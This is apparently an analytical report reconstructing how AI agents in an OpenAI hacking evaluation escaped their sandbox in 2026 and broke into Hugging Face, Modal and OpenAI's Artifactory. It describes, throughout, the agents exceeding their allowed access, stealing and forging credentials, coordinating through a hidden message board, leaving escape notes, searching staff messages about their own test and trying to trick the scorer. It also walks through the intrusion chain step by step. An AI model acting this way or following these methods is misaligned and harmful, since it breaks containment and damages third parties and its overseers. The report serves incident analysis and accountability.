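By the morning of 10 July the agents had internet access, a base on Modal and access tokens for 14 Hugging Face users, but they had not yet entered Hugging Face's servers. The tokens only let them do what those users could do, such as publish datasets, but this was enough for them to get in. The weakness at this stage was that working credentials were publicly available. The tokens probably saved the agents some work, since Swarm traces found that agents had also tried to build programs to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that keep bots from opening accounts.

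### A dataset that exposed a server's secrets

Hugging Face shows previews of datasets on its website. Programs called workers open each dataset and return its first rows. At 04:35 UTC on 11 July, an agent running the internal research model uploaded a dataset that contained, in place of data, a pointer to a location inside the worker. Three minutes later, the worker returned its own settings as if they were rows of data. The settings included credentials for Hugging Face's production environment, the live systems that serve its users.

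Hugging Face restricted where a user-supplied dataset could load its contents from, but noze explains that the check covered only web addresses, not files on the worker's own disk. The agent could therefore load those files without running any code.

The credentials were on the message board by 05:04, and agents in other test runs repeated the method. One of them used a posted credential to obtain two cloud-storage keys, then reported on the board that the keys worked. That afternoon an agent found a different bug of the same general kind, in which a malformed file made a worker return data from adjacent memory.

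### Commands on production machines

The next weakness let agents run their own commands. Hugging Face's workers accepted dataset settings that contained templates, which are pieces of text with blanks for a program to fill in. Nothing restricted what could go in the blanks, so an agent could put code there and the worker would run it, a technique called template injection. OpenAI says an agent first confirmed, without running a command, that the method would work. The first known command followed soon after, at 16:07.

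Hugging Face's first disclosure described both ways in as methods of running code. Its later timeline corrected this, showing that production secrets had leaked eleven and a half hours before the first known command. Monitoring only for unexpected commands would not have detected the intrusion during that time.

In the evening an agent wrote a small control program and installed it on the workers. Every five seconds, the program checked a public Hugging Face dataset for new commands, ran them and uploaded the results to the same dataset. This let the agents direct the hijacked workers without connecting to them directly, and the traffic went to Hugging Face's own site. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) takes its title from "dead drop", the spies' term for a hiding place where one person leaves something for another to collect. By OpenAI's count, agents ran code on 41 production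 workers.

### Administrator access in under 13 hours

Hugging Face runs its workers on Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across groups of machines called clusters. Each container and machine has an identity that determines what it may do. The agents spread mainly by taking over these identities.

The agents first used the cloud provider's service for giving each machine temporary credentials. Containers on the machine could also reach that service, so an agent inside a worker could pose as the machine. At 19:53, according to noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, an agent started a container with the machine's entire disk attached, which gave it root access to the machine. The agents then ran self-restarting copies of their foothold on eleven machines.

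The biggest jump in access came at 22:43, when an agent used a stolen credential belonging to a shared connector, a tool for managing access to the clusters. The connector's account had mistakenly been put in a group with unlimited rights, so the agents became administrators of several internal clusters. noze judges, probably rightly, that this one line of configuration helped the agents more at that moment than every zero-day in the chain. Ordinary permission limits did work where Hugging Face had set them correctly. An agent powered by GPT-5.6 Sol had also obtained a machine's temporary credentials, but when it tried to list more of the cluster and read its secrets, Kubernetes denied the requests.

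In OpenAI's milder account of the connector step, the agent used the credential around midnight, listed about 54 destinations and got read-only access to a cluster's inventory. The two accounts are compatible if Hugging Face described what the credential allowed and OpenAI described what the agent did with it. Early on 12 July, agents went beyond reading and created their own containers in two connected clusters.

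OpenAI says the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code in one worker to having administrator-level and machine-level access across multiple clusters. If the connector gave them full rights at 22:43, they had administrator access only about six and a half hours after the first command. OpenAI's figure probably covers the time until they had shown they could make changes.

These were well-known kinds of weakness. Elastic, which sells security software, calls the path familiar and says its existing detection rules watch for such behaviour. It has an interest in saying so, and matching rules to an attack afterwards is much easier than catching it live. Willison, who sells no such product, called the attack very sophisticated. Both descriptions fit, because the agents exploited common mistakes together with newly found flaws, and did so very quickly.

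### The company network and the source code

The agents found more credentials as they spread. At 20:18 on 11 July they took a key to Hugging Face's VPN, a private network that lets approved devices reach internal systems from anywhere. They could take it because Hugging Face had stored powerful keys where a hijacked worker could get at them. An hour later they joined a hijacked Hugging Face machine to the network, according to noze. On the evening of 12 July they also joined the container on Modal, so a machine outside Hugging Face counted as one of the company's own devices.

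According to noze, the agents could reach 181 devices from there. Chaos Labs' *The swarm that wasn't supposed to exist* (2026), a write-up of OpenAI's conference talk, lists 181 "rooted nodes", which would mean 181 machines under the agents' full control. This is hard to believe, because OpenAI's report confirms root access on "at least one" production machine, and Hugging Face's timeline places copies of the agents on eleven. The 181 were probably devices the agents could see on the network.

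Hugging Face's private source code was available only from inside this network, and the VPN let the agents reach it. Shortly before 01:00 on 13 July, agents downloaded four private code repositories. They also took the full change history of one of them.

The agents also stole a key Hugging Face used to sign the digital tokens that prove who someone is. This was more dangerous than any single password, because anyone holding the key could make valid tokens without stealing them. On 12 July an agent used a forged token to download a private 731 MB CyberGym file from a user's account to the Modal container. A few hours later an agent brought the file into OpenAI's test environment through Artifactory.

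Agents also obtained credentials for production databases, cloud accounts, dozens of outside services and the company's internal messaging system. Swarm traces identifies that system as Slack and found that agents searched it for information about their evaluation.

### What the agents copied

Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym. This fits the agents' interest in passing their test. But Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns that the number is easy to mistake for the full extent of the intrusion. It excludes the source code, credentials and staff messages, which are not customer content, and records of users' searches on the dataset server, which Hugging Face counts as operational metadata.

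OpenAI says in its report that agents took selected rows and archives from private datasets, and that one agent read ten protected rows of a dataset for evaluating models. It doesn't name these datasets or say how many there were, so outsiders can't check whether Hugging Face's figure of five datasets includes them all.

The agents also read an internal database behind the dataset server. They never wrote to it, and Hugging Face's network traffic records rule out bulk copying, according to noze. The records are fairly good evidence, since copying a whole database would produce far more traffic than a few queries.

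The agents put some private material in public places. One agent encrypted a private 16 MB CyberGym archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public Hugging Face dataset. Another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one, and OpenAI does not say whether they were encrypted. Swarm traces found Hugging Face access keys in material that agents had stored in public web links. The links stayed online for more than two months, though Hugging Face says it revoked the keys in July.

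### What the agents did not change

Hugging Face found no tampering with its users' public models or datasets, or with Spaces, the apps that people host on its site. The agents did, however, publish new datasets and reuse at least one public dataset repository to store private data, so the claim can only mean that they did not alter other people's existing work.

Many people download models and software from Hugging Face and run them on their own computers, so an attacker who altered a popular package could break into thousands of other organisations. That would have been far worse than the theft of benchmark files.

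There is strong evidence against tampering with packages and container images. Hugging Face checked their digests, short fingerprints computed from a file's contents that change if even one character does, and they matched the expected values. For models and datasets, Hugging Face has published only its conclusion, and noze noted in July that no outside forensic team had confirmed it. Hugging Face had an incentive to reassure its users, but OpenAI, which could see what its agents were attempting, also reports no such tampering.

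The agents came closest to altering Hugging Face's software on 13 July. Using a stolen key, they modified a private code repository and opened a draft pull request, a proposal to merge a change into the main code. This set off Hugging Face's automatic testing system, which ran the agents' code and sent a signal out over the network. OpenAI says the change was never merged, released or put into production. It doesn't say who closed the request and deleted the branch, the separate copy of the code that held the change.

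noze reports that Hugging Face's review found "no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes", which seems to contradict this. But noze also mentions that an agent opened a pull request, so Hugging Face evidently knew of it. The likeliest explanation is that the review described what remained after someone had deleted the branch. Hugging Face does confirm that the agents had permission to write to its code. Its software stayed clean at least partly because they didn't use that permission for anything worse.

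### Reconciling the numbers

Several large numbers circulate for the size of the attack, and they mostly count different things.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 17,000 | Events in the attackers' log when Hugging Face first disclosed the intrusion on 16 July |
| 17,613, usually rounded to 17,600 | Individual actions in Hugging Face's later reconstruction |
| About 6,280 | Groups into which Hugging Face sorted those actions |
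| Over 80,000 | Scripts and other data that Swarm traces pieced together from public links |

The first three almost certainly describe the same activity. Hugging Face gives the exact total of 17,613 in an animated replay of the attack, and the daily totals add up to it. Each group contains just under three actions on average. Hugging Face also loosely referred to "tens of thousands" of actions in its first disclosure, though its log held about 17,000. The 80,000 items should not be added to the actions, because agents may never have run some of the scripts, and Hugging Face says they duplicate material it already had.

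The total includes 4,914 actions from 9 and 10 July, before the agents entered Hugging Face's servers. The recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for only about two and a half. Dubach notes that Hugging Face had to correct its wording on this. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions.

The total is also a minimum, because the reconstruction depended on logs from the Modal container. Agents that reached Hugging Face by another route, such as Artifactory or a screenshot service, may not have been counted.

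### What each company could see

Hugging Face could see what happened to its own machines, so it knew which permissions the connector had, whether anyone had written to the database and whether its packages had changed. OpenAI could learn these things only from what its agents saw or from Hugging Face. OpenAI's count of 41 workers, for example, seems to come largely from reports that hijacked workers sent back. But Hugging Face could not see the message board, the agents' reasoning or the test they were taking.

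Hugging Face also had trouble reading the evidence, because the agents had split, compressed and scrambled much of the data they sent. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that Hugging Face recovered after it worked out the key.

OpenAI could trace an action to the agent that took it, and to that agent's task and model. To do this, OpenAI reviewed 7 billion log entries, according to Chaos Labs.

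The best evidence that both companies were describing the same attack comes from 20 July, before they had worked out a shared version of events. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its own investigation had marked them as stolen. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory and the same Organization 1 account. Later agreement between the companies is weaker evidence, because OpenAI helped with Hugging Face's timeline of 27 July.

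The public links give outsiders a partial check on both. A script left in a public link shows what an agent tried to do, but often not whether it worked, and the logs that could settle this belong to the two companies. *The Great Escape* (Fetterman, 2026), an analysis for the security group Cisco Talos, calls the agents' activity "fully traceable through public records", which is too strong for what happened inside Hugging Face.

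### Which model did what

Agents running the internal research model carried out the main chain of break-ins. They found the 14 user tokens, uploaded the first dataset that exposed secrets, wrote the control program and gained root access on a production machine. They also used the connector's credential and got into the company's cloud accounts, private network, source code and messaging system.

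OpenAI describes a much narrower role for GPT-5.6 Sol:

- One agent checked that exposed user credentials worked and created a new repository on the site.
- Another repeated the template attack on a different worker and ran code there, but Kubernetes blocked its attempts to go further.
- A third used a worker's credential to copy a small number of rows from a private dataset into a public one.
- A fourth took a credential from the message board and read the ten protected rows of the evaluation dataset.

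The released model, with its usual safeguards off or reduced, broke into a production machine and exposed private data. OpenAI does not report that the model gained root access, entered the company network or copied source code.

This division comes from OpenAI's records, since nothing in Hugging Face's logs would show which model had written a command. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Sol, so it also has a commercial reason to prefer that the model's role be small. But it disclosed several acts by GPT-5.6 Sol that Hugging Face could not have traced to the model, so it is less likely that OpenAI deliberately tried to hide the model's part. The list is weak evidence of what GPT-5.6 Sol could have done alone, because its agents could read the message board, where agents running the other model had already posted working credentials.

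## Why detection took days and how the agents were stopped

Hugging Face's security team cut off the intruders' network access on 13 July, and its record of the attack ends at 14:14 UTC that day, according to noze. That was 57.5 hours after the agents first obtained a server's secrets. OpenAI, which was running the agents, took another week to find out what they had done.

### How Hugging Face caught the intrusion

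Hugging Face says it first noticed the attack through a system that uses a language model to pick out important security alerts. Several alerts together pointed to a break-in. In its disclosure on Thursday 16 July, the company dated the detection to "earlier this week", probably Monday 13 July, the day of the lockout. The agents had got in early on Saturday.

Hugging Face's fuller timeline of 27 July is less favourable to the company. According to noze's summary, several security tools picked up signs of the attack while it was going on, but Hugging Face's alerting didn't rate them as serious enough and nobody connected them in time. The two accounts are consistent if the company made the connection late. Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that signals didn't reach responders that quickly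 over the weekend of the attack.

Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the hijacked machines. It also blocked its containers from reaching the cloud service that had let an agent pose as a whole machine, and it asked Modal to shut the agents out of the customer's container. METR found that some of the remaining agents noticed their keys had stopped working. One took an error message to mean that a service was overloaded and decided to wait. Another posted on the message board that its Hugging Face token no longer worked. Hugging Face could not stop the agents themselves, because they ran on OpenAI's machines.

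Hugging Face also went to law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) names the agency as the FBI. The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters couldn't establish whether it had opened an investigation. After OpenAI came forward, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

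### Commercial models and the forensic work

Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. According to noze, the later timeline names Claude Opus and Fable, both made by Anthropic. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It ran the model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

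Hugging Face's claim is believable, even though the company has an interest in promoting open models. METR had the same problem when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the agents' transcripts. OpenAI's classifiers interfered with the analysis until OpenAI switched them off for METR, which METR calls crucial to its work. Hugging Face had no such exemption during the emergency.

The blocked requests probably didn't prolong the attack. The agents had carried out 16,483 of their recorded actions by the end of 12 July, so a log of more than 17,000 events must run well into the final day. By the time Hugging Face analysed the full log, the intrusion was over or nearly over. The filters delayed Hugging Face in finding out what the agents had taken.

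### The mass exit of 12 July

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a day and a half before the lockout, a large fraction of the agents on the message board stopped running at the same moment. They included the agent that had first run commands on Hugging Face's servers and had since become one of the attack's main coordinators. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to sort through the evidence, and the model identified eleven agents as the most important coordinators, all of which had stopped by early on 12 July.

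METR couldn't establish why the agents stopped. They came from at least two batches with different start times, and METR saw none of them discuss a moment when many would run out of their computing budgets. It therefore thinks an unexpected outside process killed them, though it didn't examine the ends of their transcripts to confirm this.

OpenAI's technical report doesn't mention the exit. If staff had stopped these agents out of suspicion, OpenAI would have had good reason to say so, which makes a crash or a routine shutdown more likely. The agents might also have caused the exit themselves. They had been trying to force their containers to reset, and some had crashed their own machines in other experiments, but METR saw no sign that the reset attempts had worked by 13 July.

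The attack slowed a lot after the coordinators left. Hugging Face's daily totals work out at about 320 actions an hour on 11 July, 160 on 12 July and 80 on 13 July up to the lockout. METR attributes the decline partly to the coordinators' exit and partly to the agents having found little at Hugging Face that would help them trick the scorer. The remaining agents could still do serious damage, and they copied the private source code almost a full day after the coordinators had gone. But Hugging Face's defenders did not end the attack alone, and it was much weaker on 13 July than it had been on 11 July.

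### The attack on OpenAI's own systems

While some agents were breaking into Hugging Face, others attacked the OpenAI systems around them. OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in, but it eventually set off the alarm.

On 9 July, agents planted the fake CyberGym image in Artifactory. By 03:06 UTC on 13 July they had prepared the attack through Artifactory's Ruby flaw and were waiting for other agents' signal to proceed. At 08:46 they carried it out and forged an administrator's token with the signing key they stole. Half an hour later they used the token to list Artifactory's users, groups and permissions. Hugging Face locked them out five hours after that.

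The next entry in OpenAI's table of events is for 19 July. METR's inquiry covered events only up to 13 July, so very little is public about the six days in between, although the message board's storage has entries up to 19 July.

On 19 July, agents in a separate test run found the encrypted signing key, the material needed to decrypt it and code for forging tokens, all of which earlier agents had left in parts of Artifactory's storage that anyone could read without logging in. The new agents ran on a second internal model, from the same family as Astra, which was then OpenAI's next model. They used what they found to make themselves administrators, as the earlier agents had. The earlier agents hadn't needed to keep a hidden program running inside Artifactory, because anyone with the key could create a new administrator login at any time.

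That day's agents went well beyond Artifactory:

- They adapted a published attack on a recently disclosed flaw in the Linux kernel, broke out of an Artifactory container and took over the machine underneath.
- They became administrators of a Kubernetes cluster.
- They read 956 secrets from the cloud service where OpenAI kept passwords and keys for this environment.
- They created load balancers, which route internet traffic to internal machines, and may have exposed part of the research environment to the internet.
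- Inside the test itself, an agent took control of the connection points that other agents were using to reach its target.

The 956 secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that agents used them to interfere with the monitoring. It also doesn't make clear how much of the day's activity came from the second internal model.

OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products. This claim rests on OpenAI's own investigation, though OpenAI says CrowdStrike worked on validating the company's account of what the models did inside its network.

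### From an alarm at OpenAI to a match with Hugging Face

OpenAI had already contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

Hugging Face's disclosure had described a swarm of automated actions from short-lived sandboxes, apparently run with software built for security research. OpenAI had recently launched tens of thousands of hacking agents in sandboxes and had known since 5 July that such agents had taken over Artifactory. Somebody at OpenAI should probably have checked for a connection, though it is easier to see in hindsight and the disclosure didn't mention ExploitGym, CyberGym or any OpenAI address. If Hugging Face had already found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory by 17 July, the companies could have identified the connection three days sooner by comparing their evidence.

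At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July (5:03 a.m. in San Francisco), a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual identity and permission requests made under roles belonging to Artifactory. Nothing in the alert indicated that Hugging Face was involved. Responders linked the alert to an ExploitGym run and began stopping the active runs at 17:37.

Much of the worst damage to OpenAI's systems came in the five and a half hours before the shutdown began at 17:37. Agents were reading the 956 secrets at 14:43, had taken over the underlying machine by 15:59 and created a new administrator account at 16:48. At 17:34, agents captured a flag by exploiting a memory flaw in the target program, which was the task they had been given in the test.

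A file that agents had used to steal the signing key then led OpenAI's investigators to the Organization 1 account, where they found Hugging Face credentials on 20 July. When they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two of them, and realised that the two companies might be investigating the same incident.

The attack on Hugging Face triggered no alarm at OpenAI. OpenAI found out because its agents had also attacked OpenAI itself, and because Hugging Face had tracked which credentials the intruders took. Without the activity of 19 July, OpenAI could have taken much longer to find out. It says the monitoring it has since introduced would have caught the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

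### How long the delay was

The answer depends on which events one counts from and to. The times below are in UTC.

| From | To | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| First internet access after the restart, 8 July, 00:06 | OpenAI's alarm, 19 July, 12:03 | 11.5 days |
| First secrets taken from Hugging Face, 11 July, 04:38 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, 20 July | About 9 days |
| Last recorded action against Hugging Face, 13 July, 14:14 | OpenAI's alarm, 19 July, 12:03 | 5.9 days |
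| First secrets taken from Hugging Face, 11 July, 04:38 | Last recorded action there, 13 July, 14:14 | 2.4 days |
| OpenAI's alarm, 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI begins stopping the runs, 17:37 | 5.5 hours |

The 11.5 days are the best measure of how long OpenAI went without noticing the July escape. This measure favors OpenAI because it leaves out the internet access in May and June and the alarms of 27 June and 5 July. The nine days measure how long OpenAI took to learn that its agents had harmed someone else. That figure is approximate because OpenAI hasn't published the hour it made the connection. The 5.9 days mean that nothing OpenAI did after its alarm could have shortened the attack on Hugging Face.

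Reuters reported on the delay a month before OpenAI published these times. Its sources dated the attempted escape to around 9 July, and Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf dated the intrusion to 11–13 July. Reuters concluded that "at least a week" had passed between the first troubling behaviour and when OpenAI realised it was responsible. That estimate was cautious, since Reuters' own dates put about 11 days between the attempted escape and the companies' first contact around 20 July.

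Other coverage was less cautious. In July, Fortune wrote that the agents had reportedly been loose for a week before OpenAI noticed they had escaped, which is several days too short. On 26 August, Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI didn't know of the breach until a week after it happened. That is about right if the week is counted from the end of the intrusion.

An OpenAI spokeswoman told Reuters that its story had "several inaccuracies" but didn't respond when asked what they were. OpenAI's technical report dates the escape a day earlier than the story does, which makes the delay longer. It also gives a different date for the first contact with Hugging Face, 17 July, though Wolf and Reuters' other sources may have meant the first contact about OpenAI's own role. The two accounts agree on the dates of the intrusion and on the weekend when OpenAI found the first clues.

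To explain the delay, people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once, which produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. This would explain why nobody had read the transcripts. It is a weaker explanation for the lack of an alarm, because the agents had sent millions of odd requests through Artifactory.

### Shutting down the agents and the models

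In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six pods (groups of containers) that the agents had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for the message board, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made. OpenAI's table of events lists only one administrator account created after the July rebuild, on 19 July, so it isn't clear when agents made the others.

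On the same day, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. It cut the research sandboxes off from Artifactory and at first denied them any outbound network access. It also wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had taken over, and began to rebuild the whole compromised cluster, along with its database and storage.

Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July, staff reported that they had stopped all work involving the internal research model's family and locked down the weights, the files of numbers that make up a model. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal research model and the models derived from it. The last known shutdown came on 29 July, nine days after OpenAI had connected its agents to the break-in. It involved one more version from the same family, which had been handling a small amount of traffic. OpenAI doesn't explain why it needed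 the later steps if everything had stopped by 23 July, but the first sweep probably missed some copies.

GPT-5.6 Sol stayed in service, and METR used it to analyse the transcripts. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the internal research model and that even OpenAI's own researchers couldn't use it. METR could therefore study the records of what the model had done but couldn't run it.

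## How the public account changed from July to October 2026

Later accounts changed four things that OpenAI had told the public, or let it assume, in its 21 July post: how many services its agents had entered, what kind of model had led the attack, who had discovered the attack, and how well the test was isolated. OpenAI learned some of the missing facts only as it investigated, but it must have known others when it wrote the post.

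### From the first post to the list of 19 incidents

When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it couldn't tell whether the attacker had tricked a commercial model into ignoring its safeguards or was running an open-weight model with none. On 21 July, OpenAI identified its own models as the attacker. Its post gave no dates for the attack and switched between "the models" and "the model", which may have encouraged the idea of a single agent. Reuters' first story, *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026), described "an autonomous agent".

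People who knew OpenAI well soon asked for more information. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, quoted Helen Toner, a former board member, and John Schulman, a co-founder who has since left. Schulman wanted a detailed transcript. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research posted 13 points for OpenAI to explain. On 23 July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided reporters' questions about the attack. The next day the company promised a technical report but gave no date for it, and Reuters published its story on the delay.

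Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, gave OpenAI a friendly quotation for its post. Within days he was asking for the details of the hack and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. On 27 July, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI* that problems were emerging in OpenAI's account.

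Hugging Face published its long timeline that same day, and OpenAI added seven points to its own post on 28 July. Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026) then identified Modal Labs as the company whose customer the agents had hacked.

On 5 August two OpenAI employees, the safety researcher Eric Wallace and the security engineer Michael Dalton, described the message board and the events of May in an invited talk at the Black Hat conference. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, pointed out that OpenAI had not published this information in a written report. Forlini relied on another outlet that had attended the talk, so some details reached readers at third hand. The article says the agents entered Hugging Face's servers on 9 July, but that was the day they took over the container on Modal. They entered Hugging Face's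 servers two days later, and the public record doesn't show whether the speakers or the reporters confused the two dates.

The account kept changing after OpenAI and METR published their reports on 26 August. In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found that agents had probed Hugging Face in May, according to *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal. By mid-October, OpenAI's public list of agent misbehaviour had reached 19 incidents, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

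| Date | Source | What was new | What it corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An autonomous AI system had broken in | First account |
| 21 July | OpenAI | OpenAI's models were responsible | Hugging Face's guesses about the attacker's model |
| 24 July | Reuters | OpenAI hadn't noticed for days; agents had left notes on how to escape | The impression that OpenAI had caught the attack |
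| 27 July | Hugging Face's timeline | Exact dates, number of actions, an outside launchpad | Its own first description of how the agents got in |
| 28 July | OpenAI | Four accounts on four services; Artifactory named | The phrase "pre-release model" |
| 28–29 July | Reuters | Modal named | The idea that the agents had entered only Hugging Face and one unnamed provider |
| 29 July | OpenAI | CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research named | Earlier mentions of unnamed "external advisors" |
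| 5 August | OpenAI's Black Hat talk | Message board, events in May, takeover in early July | Reports of one agent acting alone |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR | Time of the alarm, missed warnings, each model's part | Several dates from the talk |
| 17 September | Claims Journal | Probing of Hugging Face from 13 May through two users' accounts | OpenAI's narrower account of that day |
| 16 October | Forlini | 19 incidents, from January to October | The impression that July was a single lapse |

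### How many services the agents entered

On 21 July OpenAI named Hugging Face as the only outside company whose systems its agents had entered. A week later it counted four accounts on four other services, plus "a few accounts" from other tests.

This change came partly from the narrow wording of OpenAI's first post. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders had found the Organization 1 account by 20 July, so OpenAI knew of at least one more service when it published that post. It may have left Organization 1 out to warn the account's owner first, and it did call its findings preliminary. OpenAI may have found the other accounts only later, since it wrote on 28 July that it was still finding such cases.

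It is harder to judge how much reporters influenced the update. In TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* (2026), Rob Thubron wrote that OpenAI had "since admitted" to the four accounts, which makes the update sound like a reply to the Modal story. But the 29 July version of the Modal story already mentions the update, and Hugging Face's timeline had described an unnamed outside provider before then. OpenAI may have been responding to the timeline or to Reuters' questions, or it may have just been ready to publish the update.

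Reuters publicly named Modal when OpenAI would not, and a source told Reuters that Modal was one of the four services. This supports the inference that the account OpenAI described as a relay was the Modal customer's container.

Hugging Face then had to correct its own account. Forlini noticed on 29 July that it had "quietly updated" its post to make clear that nobody had compromised Modal's infrastructure. Dubach argues that changes like these are a failure of public reporting only if a company makes them silently, because a dated correction preserves what the company knew and when. By that standard, OpenAI handled its corrections better than Hugging Face handled this one, because OpenAI put dated updates above its original text and left that text unchanged.

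OpenAI's August report described Modal and Organization 1 but gave no new total. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reported that by 26 September OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity". This figure can't be compared with July's figure of four services, because it also covers other tests and a warning doesn't mean that agents broke in.

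### What the "pre-release model" was

On 21 July OpenAI wrote that "an even more capable pre-release model" had taken part alongside GPT-5.6 Sol. On 28 July it said the model was an internal prototype that it had never intended to release, although most readers would take "pre-release" to mean that a release was coming.

OpenAI knew its own plans for the model on 21 July, so it didn't need an investigation to make this correction. Forlini read it as a response to worries that the first post had caused, which is the most likely explanation. But the new wording caused another misunderstanding. OpenAI wrote that no models "planned for upcoming release" were involved, which was literally true but left out GPT-5.6 Sol, a model involved in the incident that had just gone on sale. Forlini reported OpenAI as saying that none of the models that exploited Hugging Face were intended for public release.

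The number of models was also unclear. Brockman told Fortune in July that OpenAI had mentioned two models out of "a combination of different models". In August OpenAI said that two models were involved in the Hugging Face break-in, and that another internal model, active on 19 July, came from the same family as its next product, Astra. According to Dubach, OpenAI had earlier said that Astra itself was not involved, and nothing in the August report contradicts that. But readers of the July updates could not have known that a model closely related to Astra had attacked OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI hasn't said when it worked out which model was responsible, so it may have found out later or left this out of the July updates.

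### Who discovered the attack

In its first post, OpenAI described how its models had run code on Hugging Face's servers, then wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". In the next sentence it said that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems. A reader could easily conclude that both companies had caught the attack.

Only Hugging Face had, because OpenAI's alarm on 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI. OpenAI published its post two days later, so the first wording was misleading at best.

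Reuters corrected the impression on 24 July, a month before OpenAI published the times. Reuters' story can't be shown to have forced OpenAI to publish them. OpenAI might have done so anyway, because on 21 July it had promised to share more once its investigation was complete. But OpenAI didn't say when or how it had found out in its update of 28 July.

The Record wrote that it was unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's forensic analysis. OpenAI probably would have, though perhaps more slowly, because it found the stolen Hugging Face credentials while investigating its own alarm, and that would have been enough to make it ask questions. Hugging Face's work let the two companies confirm the match on the same day.

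### How isolated the test was

In its 21 July post, OpenAI called the test environment "highly isolated". That described the environment's design, but OpenAI knew by then that the isolation had failed, and the same post disclosed the exception for installing packages and the escape through it. The post didn't mention that the isolation had also failed earlier, although OpenAI's own responders had found on 5 July that someone had taken over Artifactory.

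Some of the earlier history probably came from new findings. OpenAI had to search old logs and transcripts to reconstruct what agents had done in May. The people who wrote the July post may not have known that another team had seen agents on the internet late that month. They are much more likely to have known about the takeover, which had forced a rebuild two weeks earlier.

The public learned of the earlier problems in stages. Reuters reported on 24 July that agents had left notes with instructions for escaping OpenAI's constraints. OpenAI confirmed the notes at Black Hat on 5 August and also mentioned the July takeover. In the August report, it also disclosed the internet access in May and the alert of 27 June, but it still claimed in a heading that its tests "were conducted in a secure environment". By October, according to Forlini, OpenAI had "blocked models from accessing the live internet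 during training or evaluation".

### What company statements and anonymous sources can establish

In its story on the delay, Reuters said how many sources it had for most of the claims. Three people described the notes, and OpenAI later confirmed that agents had left notes for one another. Two said that staff had found clues in the logs on the weekend of 18 and 19 July, which fits the alarm of 19 July. The weakest claim came from one person, who said that monitoring systems had ended up disconnected in earlier tests. Reuters couldn't link this to the attack. The story also makes the common mistake of describing only one agent, which may be among the "several inaccuracies" that OpenAI alleged but never listed.

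The anonymous sources were most useful for showing what people inside OpenAI knew and when. OpenAI had little reason to volunteer this in July, particularly while preparing for a possible stock market listing. But readers can't judge how much an unnamed source saw or what their motives were. These sources could establish that notes existed, for example, but not how many agents had read them.

OpenAI could check its logs for exact times and commands that no source could recall from memory. Its statements are most believable when they damage OpenAI and disclose facts that nobody outside could have found, such as the advice on 27 June to let the test continue. They are less believable when OpenAI says it has found no evidence of something, because that depends on how thoroughly it searched.

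In August OpenAI reported that on 13 May an agent had used one exposed Hugging Face token to look for a protein file. Wiedermann-Moeller found evidence that agents had also compromised two users' accounts and sent unusually formatted files to Hugging Face's servers, apparently to look for ways in. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had disclosed the May event. It had not disclosed everything the agents had done. Claims Journal reports that neither OpenAI nor the researchers found evidence that the probing was tied to the July attack or had led to a breach. Tom Hegel of the security company SentinelOne reviewed the findings and agreed that the behaviour matched that of OpenAI's agents.

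### The incidents disclosed in September and October

OpenAI disclosed six more incidents on 16 September, together with a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The six reports were the first under what Forlini called a new disclosure framework (2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

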